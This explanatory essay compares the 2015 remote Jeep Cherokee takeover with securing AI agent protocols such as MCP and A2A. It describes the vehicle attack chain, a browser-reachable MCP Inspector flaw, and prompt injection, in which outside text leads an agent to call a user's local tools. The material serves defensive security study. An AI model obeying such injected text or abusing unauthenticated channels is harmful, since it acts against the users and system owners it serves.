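# The 2015 Jeep takeover as a precedent for securing AI agents' message channels

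## In-vehicle networks, agent message channels and the argument from precedent

In the summer of 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of an unaltered Jeep Cherokee. They reached it through the cellular connection in its radio and sent messages over the car's internal network, which could not verify who sent them. The demonstration became one of the best-known security cases involving machines that people had not thought of as networked computers.

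Builders of AI agents now face what looks like a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, which are programs that fetch data or take actions, and by exchanging messages with other agents. The standards for those messages are only a few years old, and they leave much of the job of checking senders to whoever builds the system. The Jeep takeover is a natural precedent, but how far it helps depends on how closely agent message channels work like in-vehicle networks.

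### How a CAN bus carries messages

A modern car contains dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run one function, such as braking or steering. They exchange messages over shared wiring called a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. Foster and Koscher (2015), in *Exploring Controller Area Networks*, trace the standard to the German supplier Bosch, which began work on it in 1983 and soon brought in Intel and Mercedes-Benz. The aim was to let ECUs cooperate. A transmission's ECU can request less torque from the engine during a gear change, which spares the clutch, and the airbag controller can have the engine's ECU shut off the fuel pump after a crash. A shared bus also replaced many heavy and expensive wires between pairs of units, although according to CAN in Automation's *History of CAN technology* this saving was a by-product of the effort to add new functions.

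Each message, or frame, is short. It consists mainly of an identifier of 11 or 29 bits, a length field, at most eight bytes of data, a 15-bit checksum and an acknowledgement slot. Eight bytes can hold a speed or a few switch positions, but little more. Short frames keep delays low because no unit has to wait long for the wires to be free.

When two ECUs start sending at the same moment, the message with the lower identifier goes first. The bus has a dominant state, which stands for zero, and a recessive state, which stands for one. If any unit sends a zero, every unit reads zero. Each sender puts out its identifier bit by bit while monitoring the bus. A unit that sends a one but reads a zero is competing with a lower identifier, so it stops, and the other frame continues undamaged. Engineers can therefore give urgent messages priority over routine ones by assigning them lower identifiers,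 without a central scheduler.

This scheme works only if every unit receives every bit, so a CAN bus is a broadcast network. A frame's identifier normally gives the kind of message, such as vehicle speed, instead of an address, and any ECU that uses the speed reads the frame. In one car that Foster and Koscher describe, the speedometer and engine controller both used the speed messages, and the radio used them to adjust its volume. All three could do this without identifying the component that measured the speed. Engineers can add a receiver without changing the sender, but the frame contains no information about where it came from. Some messages, mostly diagnostic ones, use the identifier as an address. Even then, any unit can send a frame with any identifier, and the other units cannot verify the sender.

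A forged frame can carry a valid checksum. The sender computes the checksum from the frame's contents by a public formula, and each receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the results differ. Electrical interference that flips a few bits will almost certainly produce a mismatch, but a forger can run the same formula over the forged contents and attach the right answer, because the calculation uses no secret. The acknowledgement slot does not expose a forgery either, since it confirms only that at least one unit on the bus received the frame correctly.

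The designers seem not to have seen hostile senders as a problem they had to solve. *Automotive Serial Controller Area Network* (Kiencke, Dais and Litschel, 1986), the paper that introduced the bus at an engineering congress in Detroit, promised efficient and flexible message handling, and error handling that would keep the system safe in "noisy automotive environments", meaning electrical noise. Cars of the time had no data connection to the outside, so an intruder needed physical access, and someone with physical access could cut a brake line. The technical guide *CAN security* describes many present-day attacks on the bus as "inconceivable" in 1986. The frame format also discouraged including a cryptographic proof of origin, which would have taken up much of the eight bytes available. These reasons are inferred from the design and its period, not taken from the designers' own explanation.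 Bosch's *CAN Specification* (1991), the version on which modern implementations are based, introduced a longer identifier so that engineers would have more message names to assign, but it still provided no proof of who had sent a frame.

Carmakers then changed what was connected to the bus much more than the bus itself. Since 2008 every new car sold in the United States has had to offer diagnostics over CAN through a standard connector, and manufacturers have added entertainment and communications units with their own radio links. Many cars now have several buses, joined by gateways that pass selected messages between them and block the rest.

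### How messages pass between agents and tools

Two standards carry much of the traffic on the agent side. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had described it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services (*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2026). Developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026).

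Agent2Agent (A2A) handles communication between independent agents, while MCP connects AI applications to their tools and data, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. The foundation now hosts both A2A and MCP.

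Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides an MCP system into hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user has open. It coordinates the language model, keeps the full conversation and controls which connections the system may make. The host creates a client for each outside service, and each client communicates with exactly one server. The server is the program that offers the tools, such as a database query or a file search. Since the July 2026 revision, there is no lasting session between client and server, and every request carries the protocol version, the client's capabilities and a name that the client supplies for itself.

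The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a client, which requests work and may itself be an agent, and a remote agent, which does the work. The remote agent publishes an Agent Card, which describes its skills, its network address and the credentials it requires. Each unit of work is a task, which has its own identifier and passes through defined states until it is complete. The task's output is called an artifact. The client has no access to the remote agent's memory, tools or plans.

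*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) uses the example of a restaurant that needs an ingredient urgently. A slightly expanded version of the example shows where the messages go. The restaurant's manager finds on Thursday that the kitchen is short of salmon and types a request into an assistant. The request goes to the orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among tools and other agents. Neither protocol has been involved so far.

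The orchestrator first needs the stock figures. Its MCP clients have already asked each server for a list of its tools, and this list, which describes each tool, is part of the text the model reads. The model selects the inventory tool and produces a tool call, a structured request that gives the tool's name and the values it needs. The client sends the call to the inventory server, which looks up the figures and returns them, and the client then adds them to the model's input as a few more lines of text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the same sequence and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

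None of the restaurant's own tools can supply salmon, so the orchestrator contacts a fish supplier's agent. It reads that agent's card and sends an A2A message asking for a delivery by Friday. The supplier's agent opens a task. Out of the restaurant's view, it may query its own stock over its own MCP connections or hand part of the work to a third agent. It may also pause the task to ask whether trout would do, and the orchestrator then answers or asks the manager. The supplier's agent eventually returns a quote over A2A as an artifact, which the orchestrator shows to the manager. In Jones and Blount's version, two further protocols handle the checkout and proof that someone authorised the purchase.

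Each of these messages goes to a particular recipient, whereas a CAN frame goes to every unit on the wire. But a message's contents can spread beyond its recipient. The supplier's wording ends up in the orchestrator's input, next to the manager's request, and the orchestrator may repeat it to another tool or agent. The NSA's list of risks in MCP systems includes this kind of spread, in which one agent accepts another's output as valid without anyone verifying it. A model may also follow such text as if it were an instruction, a failure known as prompt injection.

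### Authentication, integrity, authorization and confidentiality

Words like "secure" and "trusted" cover several properties of a channel, four of which matter for the comparison with the Jeep.

Authentication establishes who sent a message. Ordinary CAN traffic has none, but the diagnostic services that run on top of CAN include some. Before a workshop's equipment can rewrite the software of a safety-critical ECU, it must usually answer a challenge from the ECU, and only the holder of a secret should be able to compute the answer. Foster and Koscher report that these schemes were often weak. Some manufacturers used keys short enough to find by trial and error.

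On the agent side, an MCP client can authenticate itself by attaching an access token to each request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* requires a server that uses this mechanism to reject tokens that are expired, otherwise invalid or meant for a different server. The mechanism is optional, however, and the NSA reported in May 2026 that many implementations omitted authentication entirely. The tokens are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever presents them, so the server can establish that the sender has a valid token but not necessarily who the sender is.

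A message has integrity if it arrived as the sender sent it. The CAN checksum protects integrity against interference but not against deliberate tampering. *CAN security* defines integrity more broadly, as the message being genuine, which also covers authentication. It seems better to keep the two separate, as A2A's Agent Cards show. An agent's owner can sign its card cryptographically, so that if someone changes the address on the card to divert work elsewhere, the signature no longer matches. The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed cards as a way to verify identity, but Ghumare (2026), in the second part of the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, holds that a signature establishes the card's integrity and does not settle identity. Ghumare's reading is safer because a fraudster can sign a card too, so the client still has to decide whether it should give work to the organisation behind the key.

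Authorization is the decision about what an identified sender may do. A car's radio has good reason to receive speed messages and none to operate the brakes, but the CAN standard has no rule limiting what a unit may send, so a unit that can send one frame can send any frame. A gateway can impose a rough limit by refusing to pass brake commands from the radio's side of the car, but it filters messages by the network they came from, not by sender. MCP allows finer distinctions. Its servers return one error when a token is missing or invalid and another when the token is valid but its permissions do not cover the request. An agent with permission only to read files would get the second error if it tried to change one. A2A has a comparable rule that knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to see the task, and Ghumare recommends building this in from the first day.

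Confidentiality means that only a message's intended recipients can read it. A plain CAN bus cannot provide it, since every unit receives every frame. *CAN security* ranks confidentiality below integrity and availability (whether the system keeps working) in a control system. A speed reading is hardly secret, although anyone with access to the bus can study the unencrypted messages and learn to imitate them. Agents handle contracts, health records and passwords, so a leak can do more harm. If one agent in a chain needs a credential and the request passes back through the others, every agent on the way can read the reply, so Ghumare advises sending credentials by a separate route. MCP's designers meant each server to receive only the context it needs, but the NSA warns that a client may share information freely with several servers at once.

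None of the four ensures that a message is true or well meant. The fish supplier's agent could present a valid token, send an unaltered message over an encrypted connection, stay within its permissions and still quote a price the supplier will not honour.

### The argument from precedent

Security writers often compare agents to older technology. The NSA likens MCP to early web protocols, which were also flexible and underspecified when they were released, and urges adopters to draw on lessons from earlier distributed systems. The argument from the Jeep precedent has five premises.

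1. The designers of the car's internal channel built it without authentication because they assumed that it was isolated.
2. The isolation ended when the manufacturer connected an attached component to the outside.
3. Receivers on the channel then obeyed whatever arrived.
4. Segmentation and message authentication would have prevented or limited the harm. Segmentation means dividing a system so that control of one part does not give access to the rest. Message authentication is a cryptographic check that a message came from a holder of a given key and that nobody altered it on the way.
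5. The channels that link AI agents, tools and orchestrators are alike in these respects.

The conclusion is that agent channels need the same measures.

Anyone can check the account of how the channel was built, exposed and abused against the car's design and the published work on it. But the account also includes a claim about motive, that the designers omitted authentication because they assumed the channel was isolated. The claim that segmentation and message authentication would have helped is counterfactual. It also covers two measures, one of which might have stopped the attack outright, while the other might only have made it harder or less damaging.

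The Jeep precedent applies to AI agents only if their builders relied on isolation instead of checking senders, some component opened the channel to outsiders, and the receiving agents and tools act on the messages that reach them. The remedies must also work for messages in ordinary language, not just for eight-byte frames with fixed meanings. Other similarities, such as the number of components or how quickly the industry adopted the standard, don't support the argument. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that agent channels need segmentation and message authentication. They may also need other protections.

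The following sections test these premises, beginning with what Miller and Valasek did to the Jeep.

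## What Miller and Valasek demonstrated in 2015

For five years before the Jeep takeover, researchers had shown that they could control a car through its internal network, and carmakers had repeatedly replied that outsiders could not access that network. Miller and Valasek therefore chose to attack an unaltered car remotely.

### Earlier attacks and the objection about physical access

The research largely began with the University of Washington's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010). Karl Koscher, Alexei Czeskis and colleagues, working with a group at the University of California San Diego, sent their own messages over a car's CAN bus. They could change the speedometer's display, stop the engine and interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that an attacker would first need access to the car's wiring, and that anyone with that access had simpler ways to cause a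 crash.

In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues from the two groups called the criticism justifiable and looked for ways to attack a car without touching it. They tested a moderately priced sedan, of which the manufacturer had built between 100,000 and 200,000 that year, and found several. A doctored song on a CD played normally on a computer but made the car's media player send CAN messages. Malicious software on a driver's phone could enter through the Bluetooth connection. Without such a phone, a laptop near the car could guess the Bluetooth pairing code, which took between 15 minutes and 13.5 hours in three trials. The researchers could also call the car's cellular unit from any distance and play a sound that carried the attack. Each route gave them complete control over the car's systems.

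They could get that far because a few ECUs in the sedan were connected to more than one bus, and an attacker who rewrote the software on one of them could cross from the radio's bus to the brakes' bus. In 2010 the researchers assumed that the manufacturer had separated the buses for security, but industry experts later told them that the usual reasons were bandwidth and ease of integration. An outsider looking at the wiring could therefore have mistaken the separation for a security measure.

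Miller and Valasek at first assumed that an attacker already had access to a car's internal network, and studied what that attacker could do next. They worked on a 2010 Ford Escape and a 2010 Toyota Prius, with a grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Adventures in Automotive Networks and Control Units* (Valasek and Miller, 2014) describes controlling the steering, braking, acceleration and displays in some circumstances. Control of the steering was new. It was possible because cars had begun to park themselves, which requires a steering ECU that takes commands from the bus. The pair also published their tools and the messages they had used.

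Carmakers repeated the objection about physical access. Toyota said its focus, like the whole industry's, was "to prevent hacking from a remote wireless device outside of the vehicle", and that it believed its systems were robust and secure. The objection was weaker by then because Checkoway and colleagues had already broken into a car by telephone. But those researchers had not named the model or documented their methods in detail, so their result was easier to dismiss.

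In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) wanted to demonstrate a remote attack on a named car, exactly as sold, and write out the steps so that nobody could dismiss the result. In 2014 they had compared the internal networks of many models. The 2014 Jeep Cherokee was one of three that combined many outside connections, a simple internal layout and several computer-controlled physical features, and it fitted their budget. They did not claim that other makers' cars were safer.

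### From the cellular network to the head unit

The attack began at the head unit, the car's radio and entertainment computer. Harman supplied it under the name Uconnect, and it handled navigation, phone calls, apps, an optional Wi-Fi hotspot and the car's cellular connection. It had more connections to the outside world than any other component, and it was also wired to both of the Jeep's CAN buses. One bus linked the ECUs that could do the most harm, those for the brakes, steering, engine and transmission, and the other mainly linked comfort features such as the doors, seats and climate control.

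Programs on the Jeep's head unit called each other's functions through D-Bus, a software channel used mainly between programs on the same computer. The navigation software might use it to get the car's position, for example. D-Bus can require callers to authenticate themselves, but the head unit accepted anonymous callers. It also accepted calls that arrived over a network.

Valasek and Miller first reached D-Bus through the Wi-Fi hotspot. This was a remote attack on an unaltered car, but it was limited. The hotspot cost $34.99 a month, so they assumed few owners paid for it, and its range was only about 32 metres. They then found that the head unit also listened for D-Bus calls on its cellular connection, which every owner had whether or not they paid for Wi-Fi.

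Miller and Valasek expected the carrier, Sprint, to block traffic between two customers' devices, so they bought small home cell stations that would let them connect to the Jeep directly. The stations worked but were unnecessary. Sprint's network let any of its devices communicate with any other, anywhere in the country, so Valasek could reach the Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh. An attacker needed a device on Sprint's network, not just an ordinary internet connection. The driver did not have to click on anything, and nobody had to go near the car.

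An anonymous caller could use D-Bus to do things such as track the car's position, turn up the radio or change the fan speed. The navigation software's D-Bus service also offered a function meant to run any command the caller supplied. Valasek and Miller used it to gain full control of the head unit's main processor. They had also found a programming error in the same service that would have let them run commands, but they didn't need it. The function they used worked as its programmers had intended, so a search for faulty code could have missed it.

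The pair had suspected D-Bus from the start because they reasoned that programs on one machine presumably trust each other to some extent and that nobody had designed the channel to withstand hostile callers. This fits the premise that the designers relied on isolation, although it is the attackers' interpretation, not the designers' account. In a chronology for a later, related recall, FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler Automobiles, attributed the exposure to a communications port that someone had unintentionally left open on these types of radio, so that it accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. The radio's firewall rules were also wide open by default. An outside firm had found the problem during a security test in January 2014, nine months before Valasek and Miller first wrote to the company.

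If that account is right, the manufacturer chose to connect the head unit to the cellular network but never decided to give outsiders access to D-Bus, the unit's internal message channel. The isolation of D-Bus depended on a setting that was configured incorrectly.

### From the head unit to the other ECUs

After taking over the main processor, the pair could control the radio, screen and climate controls, but not the brakes. That processor could not send messages on either CAN bus itself. A second, smaller chip in the head unit sent them at its request, but only from a built-in list of messages, most with fixed contents. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, calls this chip a gateway, and with its original software it did work somewhat like one, since it limited what the radio's side could send to the rest of the car.

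However, the main processor could install new software on the chip, because carmakers need a way to deliver updates. These normally came from a USB stick. The chip did not check new software for a cryptographic signature, which would have shown whether it came from the manufacturer. Valasek and Miller spent several weeks working out how the original software operated. They then wrote a modified version that would pass on any message from the main processor, and found a way to install it without a USB stick. Installation took about 25 seconds and restarted the head unit, which an alert driver might have noticed. A mistake at this point would have ruined the unit.

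A signature check would have blocked this route, though perhaps not every route. Valasek and Miller noticed what looked like memory errors in how the chip handled messages from the main processor. Such errors might have let them take over the chip while it was running, without replacing its software. They thought the code was weak because the link between the two processors was trusted. They never tested the errors, so their work doesn't show whether this attack would have succeeded.

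With the modified software in place, they could send any CAN message to any ECU on either bus, but they still had to learn which messages had which effects. They bought the workshop equipment for Fiat Chrysler cars, which cost more than $6,700, and recorded the messages it sent during its tests. Some of the Jeep's messages also contained the manufacturer's own checksum in the last data byte, separate from the one in the CAN standard. Miller and Valasek had not seen the formula before, so they bought a parking-assist ECU as a spare part and worked the formula out from its software. This took some time, but the formula, like the one for CAN's own checksum, used no secret key, and it also produced valid checksums for the other messages they wanted to forge.

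The workshop equipment also held the secrets needed to answer the challenges that guard an ECU against unauthorised reprogramming. Valasek and Miller recovered those secrets but did not use them in the attack, which left the ECUs' software unchanged.

### Two channels without authentication

The attack therefore used two internal channels that did not authenticate senders, D-Bus and CAN.

Popular accounts usually mention only the CAN bus. Fortune (2015), quoting the magazine *Wired*, described software that sent commands through the entertainment system to the steering and brakes, as if the head unit passed them straight through. Specialists also tended to treat the case as being about CAN. Foster and Koscher, for example, opened their article on the bus with it. The emphasis is understandable, since it was the CAN messages, not the D-Bus calls, that moved the steering wheel.

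CAN lacked authentication because it has no mechanism for checking senders, whereas D-Bus had one that the head unit did not require. A CAN frame also has a fixed meaning, while a D-Bus call names a function and supplies values for it. In the Jeep, one of those values could be a command the caller chose.

D-Bus is closer than CAN to the channels that AI agents use. Authentication is optional in MCP, as it was in D-Bus, and a tool call, like a D-Bus call, consists of a name and some values. Agent protocols include a mechanism for checking senders, which CAN lacked, but agent systems can still have the Jeep's flaw if nobody turns that mechanism on, as happened with D-Bus.

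### Speed limits and the 2016 follow-up

Valasek and Miller could cause some of the physical effects with ordinary messages, the kind that ECUs exchange all the time. These messages could flash the turn signals, lock and unlock the doors, and make the rev counter show a false reading. The more dangerous effects in their paper depended on diagnostic messages, which a mechanic's equipment normally sends. One message, meant for testing a fuel injector, could kill the engine. Another set, meant for bleeding air from the brake system, left the driver without brakes while the procedure ran. Most ECUs ignored diagnostic messages once the car was moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour.

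Steering attacks were also limited to low speeds, but for a less direct reason. The steering commands were ordinary messages, but the car's real parking-assist ECU kept sending its own, and the system shut itself off when the two sets of messages conflicted. Miller and Valasek first had to stop the real ECU from sending, which required a diagnostic message that worked only when the car was moving slowly.

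The best-known demonstration nevertheless took place on a highway, with the *Wired* reporter Andy Greenberg driving. Accounts differ on what happened. Fowler (2016), in *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*, wrote that the pair had killed the engine. The CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability-reporting centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a notice titled *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). It relays *Wired*'s report that the pair disabled the transmission and that the car had to stop and restart before it would drive normally. The notice lists killing the engine among the effects that worked at lower speeds, and adds that the pair at the time could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. This account agrees better with the researchers' paper. Losing drive in highway traffic is still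 dangerous, so the attack was not harmless even though some effects worked only at lower speeds.

In August 2016 Miller and Valasek returned to the Black Hat security conference with new tests on the same Jeep. They had studied why its safety systems rejected certain messages at speed and found ways to override genuine messages with false ones. According to NDTV's version of Fowler's story, they could now make the car brake hard, accelerate when the driver didn't intend it to, or turn sharply while speeding down a country road. One turn put the Jeep in a ditch beside a cornfield. The year before, they had managed similar things only below 5 miles per hour.

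These attacks did not come over the cellular network. SecurityWeek said that an attacker with physical access to the car's systems could carry them out, which was the condition that critics had objected to in 2010. The follow-up therefore shows only how much protection the ECUs' own rules gave once an attacker could send CAN messages. In the summary of their talk, *Advanced CAN Injection Techniques for Vehicle Networks*, Miller and Valasek said that safety-critical systems often resisted forged messages, but that their new methods could get round many of the restrictions.

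Someone could probably have combined the two results before the patch, because the chip with modified software could send any CAN message, presumably including those used in 2016. The pair did not demonstrate this, and later accounts don't always make that clear. In his 2019 article, Miller describes the remote takeover and then adds that "further research" allowed control of steering and braking at speed, without mentioning that the published attacks at speed required access to the car.

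### How many cars were exposed

Other models used the same head unit as the Jeep Cherokee, so Valasek and Miller tried to estimate how many vehicles an attacker could have reached. They scanned Sprint's network for head units that would answer a D-Bus call, without breaking into any of them. In one session they found 2,695 vehicles, with 21 duplicates by vehicle identification number. The vehicles in their scans included Dodge, Ram and Chrysler models from 2013 to 2015 as well as Jeeps.

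They used these numbers to estimate the total with a method biologists use to count animals. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists can catch a batch, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. With cars, 21 repeats among 2,695 is about 0.8%, which suggests that 2,695 vehicles are about 0.8% of a total of around 346,000.

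Valasek and Miller used a Bayesian version of the formula, which subtracts one from the size of each batch and two from the number of repeats:

2,694 × 2,694 ÷ 19 ≈ 382,000

This estimate has a standard deviation of about 89,000. Their published range, 292,000 to 471,000, extends one standard deviation either side of the estimate. Such a range should miss the true value about a third of the time, even when the method suits the data perfectly.

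The formula suited the data only roughly, as the pair acknowledged. It assumes two separate batches of 2,695 sightings. If the 21 duplicates came from a single run of 2,695, only about half as many pairs of sightings could have matched, and the estimate would fall to roughly 173,000. The formula also assumes that every vehicle is equally likely to turn up. But a car had to be switched on to respond, so one in use all day was much more likely to appear twice than one left in a garage all week. These extra repeats make the population look smaller than it is.

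The recall, by contrast, covered about 1,410,000 vehicles, according to FCA US's notice to dealers, *Safety Recall R40*. These were vehicles of the listed models, built up to 23 July 2015, with the 8.4-inch Uconnect radio. Two standard deviations above the estimate is about 561,000, so chance alone does not explain the gap. The figures differ partly because the recall counted every installed radio, including those in cars that rarely left the garage and new cars still at dealers, few of which a scan could have found. Valasek and Miller later remarked that their estimate seemed a bit low.

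Neither figure is the number of cars whose brakes or steering someone could have controlled remotely, because Miller and Valasek worked out the physical effects on one model, the 2014 Cherokee. An attacker would have had to repeat much of that work for a Ram pickup. The exposure was still serious, because a compromised head unit could have scanned for others. Miller and Valasek warned that someone could have written a worm to spread the attack from car to car, since it needed no action from the driver.

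### Disclosure, patch and recall

Valasek and Miller reported their findings to Fiat Chrysler as they made them. In October 2014 they told the company that the D-Bus service was exposed and vulnerable. In March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram the chip that sent CAN messages, and said they planned to present the work in August. In May they added that an attacker could reach D-Bus over the cellular network, not just over Wi-Fi. The company may therefore not have understood the full range of the attack until May, although its own tester had warned it about the open port more than a year earlier.

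Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July. The researchers gave advance copies of their paper to the company, to Harman, to the maker of the head unit's operating system and to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA received its copy on 20 July, and *Wired* published its story the next day.

FCA US turned the patch into a recall within three days. In its chronology filed with the regulator, FCA US (2015) wrote that NHTSA had asked for a safety recall on 21 July. An internal committee decided on 23 July that the vulnerability was not a defect, but the company submitted a recall report the same day and announced the recall on 24 July. In public, the company put more emphasis on its own initiative. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) called the recall voluntary, and FCA US (2015) wrote on its blog that it had opened the dialogue with NHTSA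 itself and acted out of an abundance of caution. Neither the company nor the regulator knew of any crash or injury caused by an attack.

Sprint's network also began to block the traffic the attack relied on. The company dated this to 23 July, while Valasek and Miller gave 24 July. The block protected cars without any action by their owners, whereas the patch took much longer to spread. Owners had to install it from a USB drive the company mailed to them, or take the car to a dealer. The figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) imply that about 80% of the recalled vehicles had the remedy by July 2016 and almost 99% a year later.

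Both measures blocked access from outside the car. Sprint's block stopped D-Bus calls from crossing the cellular network, and the update closed the services that had listened for them. When Valasek and Miller scanned their own Jeep after updating it, they found no service that accepted incoming connections. An attacker could still reach an unpatched car from within Wi-Fi range or by bringing a home cell station close to it.

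Neither measure added authentication to the CAN bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) described the defect as security vulnerabilities in the software of two types of radio, and did not include the ECUs that had accepted forged messages. In the 2016 tests, a year after the recall, ECUs in the same Jeep still acted on forged messages.

The argument from precedent is used to recommend segmentation and message authentication, but a network block and the closing of the entry point ended the remote attack. Both measures restored some of the isolation that the car had lost, and they reached cars already on the road faster than a redesigned CAN bus could have. However, they closed only one route into the head unit, and an attacker who found another might have faced the same internal networks as before. The CERT Coordination Center similarly called updates necessary but insufficient,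 and urged carmakers to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment and communications units or to limit access to them carefully.

### The lessons Miller drew in 2019

Looking back more than three years later, Miller emphasised code signing most, which means accepting new software only if it has a valid cryptographic signature. In the Jeep, and in a Tesla that other researchers attacked later, a gateway separated the head unit from the CAN bus, and the attackers reprogrammed it. Miller thinks a signature check would have made the complete attack so much harder that he and Valasek would probably have stopped after taking over the radio, without showing that they could move the steering wheel. His judgement of the effort involved is better evidence than an outsider's guess because he did the work, but it doesn't prove that code signing would have made the attack impossible, given the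 untested memory errors in the same chip.

In his article, Miller also argues that since no design can keep out every attacker, a car should be able to recognise an attack, warn the driver and perhaps switch off the advanced features that are easiest to abuse. During the research, he and Valasek successfully attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its components tens of times. The car never reported a problem to Chrysler and, in Miller's view, never took any significant defensive action.

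The other recommendations are to separate networks and reduce the number of entry points. Miller regards all of these as established practice in office network security and thinks carmakers need only apply existing ideas thoroughly, not develop fundamentally new ones. Outsiders could not tell how thoroughly carmakers had done this, because manufacturers did not publish which ECUs required signed software or which cars had a gateway between the radio and the steering.

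Miller's list does not include authenticating CAN messages, although the lack of authentication is the weakness people most often associate with the Jeep. The article gives no reason for the omission, and leaving something out of a short magazine piece doesn't show that Miller considered and rejected it. But the omission is consistent with the order of the attack. Miller and Valasek forged CAN messages only in the last step, and Miller's main recommendation would have interrupted the attack before that step.

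## Isolation: internal channels that outsiders could reach

Sprint and Fiat Chrysler ended the remote attack on the Jeep by blocking outside access to D-Bus. Anyone who leaves authentication out of an internal channel relies on outsiders being unable to reach it. The first two premises of the argument from precedent are that the designers assumed the channel was isolated, and that the isolation ended when the manufacturer connected an attached component to the outside. Whether these premises hold, for the Jeep or for AI agents, depends on what counts as isolation.

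### What isolation requires

A channel is isolated from outsiders if they have no path for getting a message into it, so a single overlooked path means it isn't isolated. That path may run through another company's equipment, or through something a customer adds years later. Authentication is easier to check, because an engineer can send a message without credentials and see whether the receiver rejects it. No test at the receiver can show that the surrounding network keeps outsiders out.

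Obscurity and private addresses both protect a channel less than isolation does. With obscurity, outsiders have a path into the channel but don't know where it is. A private address works only inside a particular network, such as an office's or a phone carrier's, so computers elsewhere on the internet can't reach it. The protection it gives depends on who else is on that network.

Valasek and Miller found that the Jeep's head unit had a private address that worked only inside Sprint's network. The car connected to websites through a different address, where D-Bus was not reachable. The car therefore seemed closed to the ordinary internet, but every Sprint customer in the country was on the network where its private address worked.

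The address also changed each time the car restarted, so an attacker could not note it down and use it a week later. However, the addresses the pair saw always fell within two blocks of about 16.8 million each, and they found other vehicles by scanning those blocks.

The Wi-Fi hotspot used good encryption, but its password was less random than it looked. The head unit's software generated the password from the time on its clock, and a new unit did not yet have the correct time. The unit in Valasek and Miller's Jeep had started from a fixed default date and generated its password 32 seconds later. Someone who knew the method would have had only a few dozen passwords to try. They checked this only on their own car, so other units' passwords may have been harder to guess.

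The evidence shows that the researchers expected Sprint to keep strangers out of the Jeep, but not that the Jeep's designers relied on it to do so. Fiat Chrysler called the open port unintentional, which suggests that nobody had considered who could reach it, and the head unit's other settings fit this explanation. Nine services on the unit were listening for connections, and eight of them, including D-Bus, accepted connections from any network the unit had joined. The ninth accepted them only from the unit itself, so whoever set up the software had a way to restrict a service to the machine but used it only for that one.

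So D-Bus supports only a weaker form of the first premise, which is that the channel's safety depended on isolation, whether or not anyone had decided to rely on it. The second premise fits better, because the cellular connection did open D-Bus to outsiders.

### Agent tools meant for one machine

MCP also began as a tool for local integration. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that the protocol's first version did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone, and attribute this to that origin. Like the usual explanation of CAN's design, this is a plausible inference by outsiders about the designers' motives.

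In a local deployment, the user's AI application starts the MCP server as another program on the same computer and exchanges text with it directly, without a network connection. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes such servers as unreachable from remote networks, so leaving out authentication does little harm. A remote server listens for requests over a network, and Zhou and colleagues say it needs the same protections as any web application.

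Some programs fall between these two arrangements. They listen for network requests, but their developers expect requests only from the same computer. MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, was one of them. The developer uses it through a page in a browser. A separate program, called a proxy, connects that page to the servers under test and can start programs on the developer's computer. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that versions before 0.14.1 had no authentication between the page and the proxy. Anyone who could get a request to the proxy could therefore run programs on the developer's computer. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

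Outsiders could get a request to the proxy in two ways. The first was to reach it directly, because some developers had exposed it to outside connections, perhaps without meaning to. In June 2025 the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned that some copies of Inspector were accessible online, where an attacker could use them directly. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* adds that a copy reachable on a local network had the same problem. Similarly, the Jeep's D-Bus service was listening on a connection where nobody needed it.

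The other way in was through the developer's browser, which worked even if no other computer could reach the proxy. A website's code runs in the visitor's browser and can make it send requests to other addresses, which is how a page loads a map or a video from another site. Some browsers treated one special address as the visitor's own computer. Oligo Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes how a malicious website could use this to send requests to services on a developer's machine and run commands there. The developer only had to visit the site while Inspector was running.

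The proxy's requests did come from the same computer, because the browser was on it. But a rule that only this machine can reach a service checks which computer last handled a message, not who wrote it. The rule doesn't keep outsiders out if any program on the machine acts on material from outside, which is most of what a browser does.

An AI agent creates a similar path when it reads web pages, emails or shared documents. If a prompt injection in that material succeeds, the agent calls the local tool. This works even if the tool has no network connection, because the call comes from the one program allowed to make it. Browser makers can address their part of the problem by blocking requests from websites to local addresses. Agent developers have no equivalent fix, because many people use agents to read outside material and then act on the user's own files.

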